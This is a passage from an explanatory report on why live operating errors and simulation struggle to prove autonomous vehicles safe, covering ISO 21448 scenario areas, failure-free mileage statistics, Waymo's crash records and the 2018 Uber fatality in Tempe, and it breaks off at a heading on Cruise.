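# Why live errors and simulation are hard to use as proof that an autonomous system is safe

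## The terms of safety assurance and the three difficulties

Safety assurance means giving people justified confidence, before and during a system's use, that the risk of harm from it is acceptably low. This is unusually hard for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Two obvious sources of evidence for judging such a system before it goes into wide use are its errors in live operation and its performance in simulation. But live errors can hurt people before anyone learns from them, and a simulation includes only what its makers put in.

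### A taxi company in a new city

A company that already runs driverless taxis in several cities may want to open in another, which is now an ordinary business step. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, was running in 15 US cities in November 2026, and it enters new ones through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

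The company first has to write down the operating domain, the conditions in which it intends the taxis to work (called the "operational design domain" in the standards). It might choose streets inside a drawn boundary with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and night, in rain but not snow, with no freeways. Any safety claim the company makes holds only within those limits. Narrowing them is also the quickest way to cut risk. In April 2026, after an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road and continued at reduced speed, Waymo barred its cars from times and places with a higher chance of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

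Harm means injury to people or damage to what they own. A hazard is a behaviour or situation that can lead to harm. A taxi that drives at speed down a lane closed for road works is a hazard, and if it hits a worker, the injury is harm. The number of hazards can far exceed the number of harms. Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 and, by the company's account, no collisions or injuries, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

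Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred. Its natural unit is the mile for taxis, the hour for aircraft and the run for software agents. The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure, so a fleet that on average enters closed lanes four times in two million miles has a closed-lane entry rate of two per million miles. The same fleet has different rates for injuries and deaths, and the rarer the event, the more miles it takes to support a claim about it. A rate is also specific to an operating domain. If the new city has trams and the old ones had none, the miles already driven are poor evidence of how the fleet will handle trams.

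All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company's main claim might be that its taxis will injure people in this city less often than human drivers do, supported by narrower claims about software, maps and remote staff. Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case. The proposal behind the parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires monitoring after deployment as well as virtual, track and real-world testing, evidently because its drafters did not think any one kind of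 test was enough.

### Why a software fault is unlike a worn part

A brake disc becomes more likely to fail as it wears. The discs in a thousand taxis wear at different speeds, and a mechanic can measure the wear with a gauge before a disc fails. Software has no such wear to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper on aircraft and other life-critical computers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center point out that software faults are present from the beginning and throughout a system's lifetime. A program is either correct or incorrect when measured against its specification, so it makes little sense to speak of its decay.

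Failures still look random, because the world feeds the program its inputs in an unpredictable order. Butler and Finelli put this into a simple model. If each input has a probability $p$ of producing a failure, and the program handles $K$ inputs per unit of time, then the probability of at least one failure within time $t$ is

$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

Small failure rates per input add up quickly. A control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours. To keep the chance of failure over those ten hours at one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input, $p$, has to be about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

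The model assumes that $p$ stays constant, but $p$ can change when a taxi company moves to a new city, because the mix of inputs changes. A flaw in the way the car reads tram signals contributes nothing to $p$ in a city without trams, but may account for most of it in a city full of them, even if the code is unchanged. Engineers call the circumstances that turn such a flaw into hazardous behaviour its triggering condition. Until that condition occurs, a fleet can drive millions of miles without revealing the flaw. Modern driving software also relies on deep learning models whose behaviour is not fully deterministic, so a car may handle a situation once and fail in it the next time, even though the flaw was there from the start.

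All the vehicles also share any fault in a release, which is one fixed version of the software installed across the fleet. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and entered 100% as the share with the defect. The seven entries should not be treated as independent failures, because the cars had the same software and met similar conditions on the same day.

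Shared software lets a repair spread as fast as a fault. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and had finished by 29 June, faster than workshops could have replaced their brake discs. But a repair is a new release, and any fault in it also reaches every car. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

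### The four areas of ISO 21448

Nothing in those cars had broken. An older standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the function itself would be safe if everything worked. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that behave dangerously without such a malfunction. Their designers may have specified the wrong behaviour, or their sensors and algorithms may not be good enough for the situation. The standard identifies functions that use machine learning as especially prone to this. It does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

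ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. A scenario is a described situation, including its actors and what they do. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) explain the four areas, using the standard's 2019 predecessor, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road-safety regulator. The glare and the erratic lead car in the table come from their analysis of a highway driving system, but are set here in the taxi company's new city.

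| Area | Do the developers know of it? | Does the system handle it? | A situation in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known safe | Yes | Yes | The car ahead brakes for a red light on a dry street. |
| 2. Known unsafe | Yes | No | In good weather, on a permitted road, low sun produces more glare than the front camera can cope with. |
| 3. Unknown unsafe | No | No | The lane markings have worn away, so the taxi follows the car ahead, whose driver is weaving. |
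| 4. Unknown safe | No | Yes | A sofa has fallen off a van. Nobody tested for sofas, but the taxi stops for any large object in its lane. |

An example of area 3 moves into area 2 for anyone who can write it down, so the weaving driver belongs in area 3 only for a company that has not thought of him. Becker and colleagues identified this case by going through the variables that officials use to code fatal crashes in a national database, and they suggested checking the lead car's path against surrounding landmarks as a possible remedy. Desk analysis like this is a third, inexpensive way to find problems, since it requires no simulation or driving.

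Assurance consists of moving scenarios between these areas. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2. A countermeasure, either a change to the system or a restriction on where it may go, moves it from area 2 to area 1 once the developers have shown that the countermeasure works. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed combine their methods. When a road test reveals a new type of situation, engineers vary it in simulation. The same experts agreed that developers are unlikely ever to discover every scenario in area 3. The scenarios left there are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the countermeasures. Developers cannot list these unknown hazardous scenarios, but the standard still requires them to demonstrate that the residual risk from them meets the acceptance criteria (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual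 risk*, 2025).

Area 1 is less settled than it looks in the scheme. Closed freeway lanes were in area 2 for Waymo after six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven more entered the closed lanes in May. The June software was supposed to move them to area 1, but in November they were back in area 2. A "closed lane" covers many scenarios that differ in cones, lighting, traffic and police behaviour, and a repair can cover the ones already on record but miss similar ones.

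### Finding faults and estimating rates

The four areas also leave out frequency, which affects a passenger's risk. If scenario $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per mile and leads to harm with probability $h_i$, the rate of harm per mile is the sum of $f_i h_i$ over all scenarios, listed and unlisted. Suppose the taxi company's engineers find and repair a thousand faults, each of which would have caused harm once in ten billion miles. Together, these repairs prevent one harmful event per ten million miles. A single missed fault that causes harm once in a million miles does so ten times as often as the thousand repaired faults would have combined.

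Real programs show the same unevenness. Butler and Finelli reprint data from an experiment in which researchers tested a program, repaired it and measured it again. One repair reduced the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.11, while a later one reduced it from 0.0026 to 0.0021. Each counts as one bug removed, so we can tell almost nothing about how reliable the program has become from the number of bugs removed.

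A method can therefore be good at finding faults but useless for estimating failure rates. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts for a simulated robot and flags a layout as an area 3 scenario when the robot violates a safety boundary during the run. This gives engineers a specific problem to fix, but it does not show how often a real robot would meet such a layout. Counting crashes over enough live miles does yield a rate, which includes crashes in scenarios nobody has listed. But the total does not identify a fault, and a record with no crashes gives engineers nothing to fix. The number of miles needed depends on the claim, and Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

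In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into a proposed two-part test by an independent assessor. The first part puts the car through predefined scenarios and records a pass or a fail, much like a driving exam. The second places it in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters are more frequent than in real life, then corrects for this statistically to estimate a crash rate. They expect the second part to reveal unknown failures as well, but these can only be failures that the simulated traffic is able to produce, even if the car's developers don't know about them.

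### How the three difficulties interlock

Live operation exposes an autonomous system to situations nobody foresaw, but passengers, pedestrians and road workers are present when they occur. A simulated taxi can crash repeatedly without hurting anyone, but it meets a weaving driver only if an engineer specified one or a model learned such driving from recorded data. The remaining difficulty is that, after release, the public encounters whatever both live operation and simulation missed.

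These difficulties are harder to manage because the company can't work on them one at a time. If it protects the public during trials by keeping a trained driver at the wheel and driving only on quiet streets in daylight, the cars also meet fewer surprises, so the trial reveals less about the service the company plans to sell. If it improves its simulator with recordings from the road, the simulator still depends on what the fleet has already driven through for any event that nobody wrote in by hand, and the new city's oddities are missing until somebody drives there. Because all the taxis run the same release, a fault that both the trials and the simulator miss goes into service in every car at once. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) concludes more generally that normal testing cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face, and that developers and operators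 need some other basis for confidence.

People often go beyond the last difficulty and claim that the worst failures come from conditions nobody foresaw. Something unforeseen almost certainly remains after testing, but whether it causes the gravest harm is a separate empirical question, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes occurred with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't refute the claim, because the figure ignores how severe the crashes were, and a scene that looks ordinary to a person can still contain a combination that no developer tested. Waymo's closed lanes also fit the claim poorly. By November the company had known of the hazard for seven months and had recalled its freeway-capable fleet over it, and California acted because a known problem had come back.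 If recurrences of known problems turn out to cause most of the harm, an assessor would do better to spend the time checking repairs than trying to imagine unprecedented conditions.

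## How many failure-free miles a safety claim needs

Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so over a few million miles, a fleet of excellent cars and a fleet of mediocre ones will probably both have caused no deaths. The taxi company wants to base its main claim on its record of live miles, so the assessor has to work out how long a clean record must be before it is evidence that the fleet is better than mediocre.

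### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a fleet's true failure rate is $\lambda$ per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk regardless of what happened on the others. The fleet's chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then about $e^{-\lambda n}$, which is Butler and Finelli's formula with miles in place of inputs.

The assessor takes the highest rate the company is willing to defend and asks how often a fleet with that rate would produce a clean record by luck. If it would do so quite often, the record is weak evidence. Most assessors accept a 5% chance of being fooled in this way, which gives

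$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

The failure-free mileage needed to support a claim at 95% confidence is about three divided by the claimed failure rate. A claim of at most one failure per million miles therefore requires three million failure-free miles. Conversely, after $n$ failure-free miles, the 95% upper bound, meaning the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at that confidence, is $3/n$. One failure raises the multiplier of three to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3, so a fleet that has had a failure can still support the same claim if it drives further.

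A 95% confidence level means that a fleet that fails more often than claimed would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Passing does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular fleet is safe, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

### RAND's figures for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to driverless cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

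Even a good fleet could fail this test. Cars with half the human death rate would have about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars with a tenth of that rate would still fail about one time in four. A company therefore has to plan a test that allows for some deaths, and Kalra and Paddock worked out two larger figures for that case.

The precision of an estimate of a fleet's death rate depends on the number of deaths observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many people had died.

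The other figure is for showing that the fleet is better than human drivers. If $\lambda_H$ is the human rate and $\lambda_A$ the fleet's, the miles needed are

$$n = \lambda_A\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_H-\lambda_A}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate, the formula gives over 11 billion miles. If the assessor is willing to let half of such fleets fail, 5 billion miles is enough.

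| What the company wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

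The bottom row requires 11 billion miles because the assumed improvement is small and deaths are rare. A 5% improvement in the death rate would raise the requirement to 215 billion miles, while a large improvement would greatly reduce it. If the cars killed people 80% less often than human drivers do, a fleet driving 580 million miles would have roughly an 87% chance of at most two deaths, which is few enough to bring the upper bound on the cars' death rate down to the human rate.

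Kalra and Paddock note that their figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and better vehicles could lower it further during the test. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone.

Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could run enough failure-free tests to gain confidence in them. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about software in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) sums up their work. A flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion hours would need three billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand. The target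 for cars is easier, because human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, assuming a speed of 25 mph.

### What prior belief can save

The zero-failure rule is based only on the miles driven. The taxi company's engineers have also analysed the design and tested the parts before any car drives alone, and it seems wasteful to ignore that knowledge. The standard way to use it is Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the cars drive more miles.

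Few assessors know enough to state a whole prior distribution for the failure rate. The rest fill the gaps with a convenient curve, and when there are no failures to count, the shape of that curve can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only how confident they are that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal, plus a lower limit that no car could beat, since tyres burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the test. A claim that is supported under that prior would also be supported under any other that fits.

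In their main example, the company wants to claim a death rate $p$ no higher than RAND's 1.09 per 100 million miles. Its engineering goal $\epsilon$ is a rate a hundred times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars meet it. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the claimed rate, because among the cars that are too dangerous, those are the likeliest to produce a clean record. With $\theta = 0.9$, the confidence after $n$ miles without a death is

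$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cars, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of 2.1. Driving $n$ miles without a failure multiplies the odds by about $e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$, which reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles. RAND's rule requires 275 million because it doesn't count earlier evidence. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs the odds to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

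Fewer miles are needed almost entirely because the assessor starts with 90% confidence. The 69 million miles only raise that to 95%, so anyone who doubts the initial 90% has little reason to accept the conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several ways to justify such a belief. A car might have a separate safety subsystem for a simple task, such as bringing it to a safe stop. If that subsystem doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could also look at similar systems that passed similar checks and find what fraction proved free of safety faults after long use. Failure-free simulated driving could add some confidence, to the extent that the simulation can be trusted.

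These kinds of evidence are reasonable, but they would have to be very strong to justify 90% confidence that cars are a hundred times safer than people. Few driverless fleets have driven far enough to supply a history. A subsystem that can stop the car helps only if something detects the danger, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may detect nothing.

The method also requires many more miles than RAND's once somebody has died. For a fleet with 43 deaths and a claimed death rate 20% below the human one, Zhao and colleagues found that classical statistics required about 5 billion miles and their method required 79 billion. In this case, the least favourable prior puts the optimistic 90% of the probability on cars so safe that a death should almost never happen, so each death is strong evidence against that possibility. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than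 the engineering goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor's stated beliefs provide no grounds for one.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo's safety data page now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is nearly RAND's 275 million. But Waymo drove most of these miles while running a taxi service, after deciding that the cars were safe enough, so they don't solve the problem of proving safety before release.

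The company counts crashes regardless of fault. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 0.01 per million miles for its cars, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. The rates were 0.67 and 3.77 for crashes with any reported injury, and 0.29 and 1.61 for crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

The 0.01 rate is about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three events in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the benchmark. Waymo may be undercounting, because it uses police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. But around forty serious crashes would have to be missing to close the gap, so the result looks solid on this measure.

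The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) considered the main obstacle to be that driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave many real crashes unreported. They therefore read the reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and kept the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of those crashes.

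Waymo's cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. Both estimates have fairly narrow margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is 0.25 to 0.40, and for injury crashes it is 0.11 to 0.32.

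Estimates from smaller subsets of the data are much less certain. The study counted three crashes with cyclists, which puts Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo itself later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, so the earlier figure was probably noise. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate, based on two crashes.

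In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage as Waymo does, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers judged the Waymo crashes for themselves, but they had to rely on the company's own mileage figures.

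### Fatal crashes and the unit of the benchmark

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, so it includes deaths in "serious injury or worse". Applying the rule to its 271.3 million miles, with the benchmark in the right unit, shows that whether the mileage is enough is a close call.

RAND's 1.09 is in the wrong unit because it measures people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. Waymo explains the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. A fleet that records its own crashes and miles is measuring the per-driver rate. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles makes human drivers look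 almost twice as safe as they are.

Teoh and colleagues provide a benchmark that counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the areas they studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over the distance Waymo has driven.

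| Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance that average human drivers would have had so few |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| One | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| Two | 2.3 | 6.3% |

With no fatal crashes or one, Waymo's rate would be below the human rate of 2.2 at 95% confidence. With two, it would narrowly miss that threshold. Going by press reports, the real number is at most two. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reported three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by 28 August 2026, but the latest, in Dallas that month, falls outside both the period and the five areas in Waymo's figures. In that crash, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, an SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the path of the Waymo, which the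 company said had slowed to about 5 mph.

One of the other two happened in San Francisco. Shaban reported that a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died. That crash belongs in Waymo's count even though nobody blames its car, because the human figures also include drivers who were waiting at a light. The comparison for deaths therefore depends on whether one more crash falls within the counted miles, so Waymo is right not to claim a result.

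The benchmark of 2.2 is only approximate because it uses data from 2021 to 2024, leaves out Atlanta, and is not adjusted for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

The San Francisco crash also affects the prior belief in Zhao and colleagues' example. If cars met the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, we would expect 0.03 deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even one would be surprising. But no software can stop a speeding driver from hitting a row of stationary cars. An assessor using such an ambitious prior would have to limit it to crashes the car helped to cause and find a human benchmark with the same limit.

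### Whether the comparison with human drivers is fair

Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS report 81%, but their underlying crash rates differ widely. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from across the urban area and made neither adjustment.

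The IIHS also left out Waymo's most minor injury reports, such as a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. Both IIHS rates are therefore lower than Waymo's, and the percentage reductions are close. The gap is wider in San Francisco, where Waymo's figures give 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS rates give about 76% fewer.

We can bias the comparison against Waymo by using its injury rate of 0.67, which includes trivial reports, and the lower IIHS rate of 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. Reporting differences could change the size of the advantage, but they don't look large enough to remove it.

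Many of Waymo's cars are empty between rides, so fewer people are exposed to injury. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty cars. 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of crashes involving cars with passengers. Empty cars must account for some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down 82%, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

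The limits on where the figures apply matter more to a company choosing its next city. Both comparisons cover only surface streets, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse separately, so they can't support claims about freeway driving. They also don't cover driving in snow, since Waymo's main cities get little or none.

Both studies use the average of all drivers on the road as their human benchmark, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this benchmark as a description of how people actually drive, but warn that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo would also like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but says that nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover.

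Kalra and Paddock cite data in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for only a small share of miles, excluding those crashes lowers the benchmark for deaths from 2.2 to roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles. A single fatal crash would then leave Waymo short of proof. Even with a similar cut to the serious-injury benchmark, Waymo's record on those injuries would easily be enough.

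The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on its data page, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

### When only one release counts

All these rates pool years of driving with different software and hardware. Passengers in the new city will ride in cars running one release, which may have a fault that no earlier release had.

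Suppose only miles driven by the current release count. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. If we assume, for illustration, that a release stays in service unchanged for eight weeks, it collects over 32 million miles.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers in 32 million miles | Expected at Waymo's pooled rate | The most the release could have and still beat the human rate at 95% confidence |
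|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.7 | Too few to estimate | Even none would not be enough |
| Serious injury or worse | 7 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Any injury | 121 | 21 | About 100 |

Eight weeks without a fatal crash is very weak evidence that a release is as safe as human drivers. Average human drivers would have about an even chance of the same record, and the upper bound on the release's rate is 9.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, over four times the human rate. The release would have to run for 34 weeks without a fatal crash to support a claim that it is no worse than human drivers. For injuries, two months could be enough to show that a good release injures people less often than human drivers do.

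It is harder to show that the new release is as good as the one it replaced. If the company raised an alarm whenever a release reached 30 injury crashes in its eight weeks, a release as good as Waymo's average would set it off about 5% of the time. A release twice as bad would almost certainly set it off, but one 20% worse would do so only about one time in four or five.

Waymo defends pooling its miles because dividing them into smaller groups reduces statistical power, and because researchers have long combined different versions of a technology. IIHS, for instance, groups automatic emergency brakes from several manufacturers to measure their general effect. Waymo also argues that it has enough miles for a comparison with the trillions that Americans drive, because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference. In its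 example, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles was a rate 71% below the human rate, and the margin of error hardly changed once the human sample passed 100 million miles.

The point about statistical power is correct, and it answers critics who think hundreds of millions of miles are too few to show anything. The defence of pooling works for the question Waymo addresses on that page, which is how its service has affected crash rates so far. The company acknowledges that whether the next release is safe is a separate question, and for that it relies on the tests and safety case it completes before each release.

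Some miles driven before a software change might still count as evidence afterward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety subsystem stays the same and catches most dangerous failures, the overall failure rate might stay roughly steady while the learned parts of the software change. They treat this as a first approximation because new software also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

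They also calculated how many failure-free miles a new version of a car needs when an assessor is unsure whether it is as safe as the old one. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example to reach 95% confidence, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count for B, which needs none of its own. At 99% certainty, B has to drive 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it has to drive 170 million, far more than A needed.

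That last figure follows from the assessor's stated beliefs, although it looks absurd. The assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 20% of doubt on the case where A is nearly perfect and B is not. More failure-free miles in A cannot reduce that doubt, and beyond a certain point they increase it, because they make a nearly perfect A more likely.

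The same mathematics applies when unchanged software moves to a new city. At 4 million miles a week, a national fleet would cover 19 million miles in about five weeks and 170 million in about ten months. A fleet in a single city would take much longer. Waymo's cars in Atlanta had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026, less than half of the 19 million an assessor would need even if already 99% sure that Atlanta was no more dangerous than the previous cities.

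## What live errors cost before they lead to a fix

Live error observation means learning about a system's faults from what it does in real operation. A fleet collects the miles for a safety claim by driving among other people, who are exposed to every failure in the count. The harm usually extends beyond the first event, because the other cars keep driving with the same fault until the company has understood and repaired it.

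### From the first error to a working repair

Learning from a live error takes five steps. The error occurs, somebody notices it, engineers find the cause, the company installs a repair, and somebody checks that the repair works. If the fleet keeps driving in the meantime, the expected number of further events is

$$N = \lambda \times m \times w,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of the event per mile, $m$ is the number of miles the fleet drives each week, and $w$ is the number of weeks between the first event and a working repair. Suppose a fault causes one event per 2 million miles, the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and the repair takes eight weeks. The company should then expect 16 more events. If one event in a hundred injures somebody, those 16 carry about a 15% chance of at least one injury.

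A small fleet takes longer to expose the fault but repeats it less often during the repair. At 200,000 miles a week, the first event would come after ten weeks on average, and only 0.8 more would be expected during eight weeks of repair work.

The delay also depends on how visible the event is. A crash is hard to miss, but a car that drives past a stopped school bus leaves no record unless a camera captures it or a witness complains. If the company notices one event in five, the first one it notices will be, on average, the fifth to occur.

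Before it knows the cause, the company can lower $m$ by keeping its cars away from the places where the fault appears. This is the quickest protection, but customers lose part of the service.

Checking the repair can take longer than making it. By the zero-failure rule, the fleet needs 6 million miles without a repeat to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is now below one per 2 million. To show that the repair has cut the rate to a tenth of that, it needs 60 million miles, or 15 weeks of driving. Engineers can replay the recorded events against the new software much sooner, but they learn little from this about variants they haven't recorded.

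### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

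The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to then wait one second, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, so it did not begin to slow until 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

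Uber was relying on the human operator to handle such cases, but she had been watching a video on her phone. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

Uber suspended its automated road tests for nine months after the crash, so they produced no further events during that time. When it replayed the sensor data from the crash through its revised software, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

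That replay weakens any argument that the death was necessary to learn something new. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so an engineer could have written down the scenario without sending a car out, and a desk review should have found the gap that live driving exposed.

### Cruise in San Francisco

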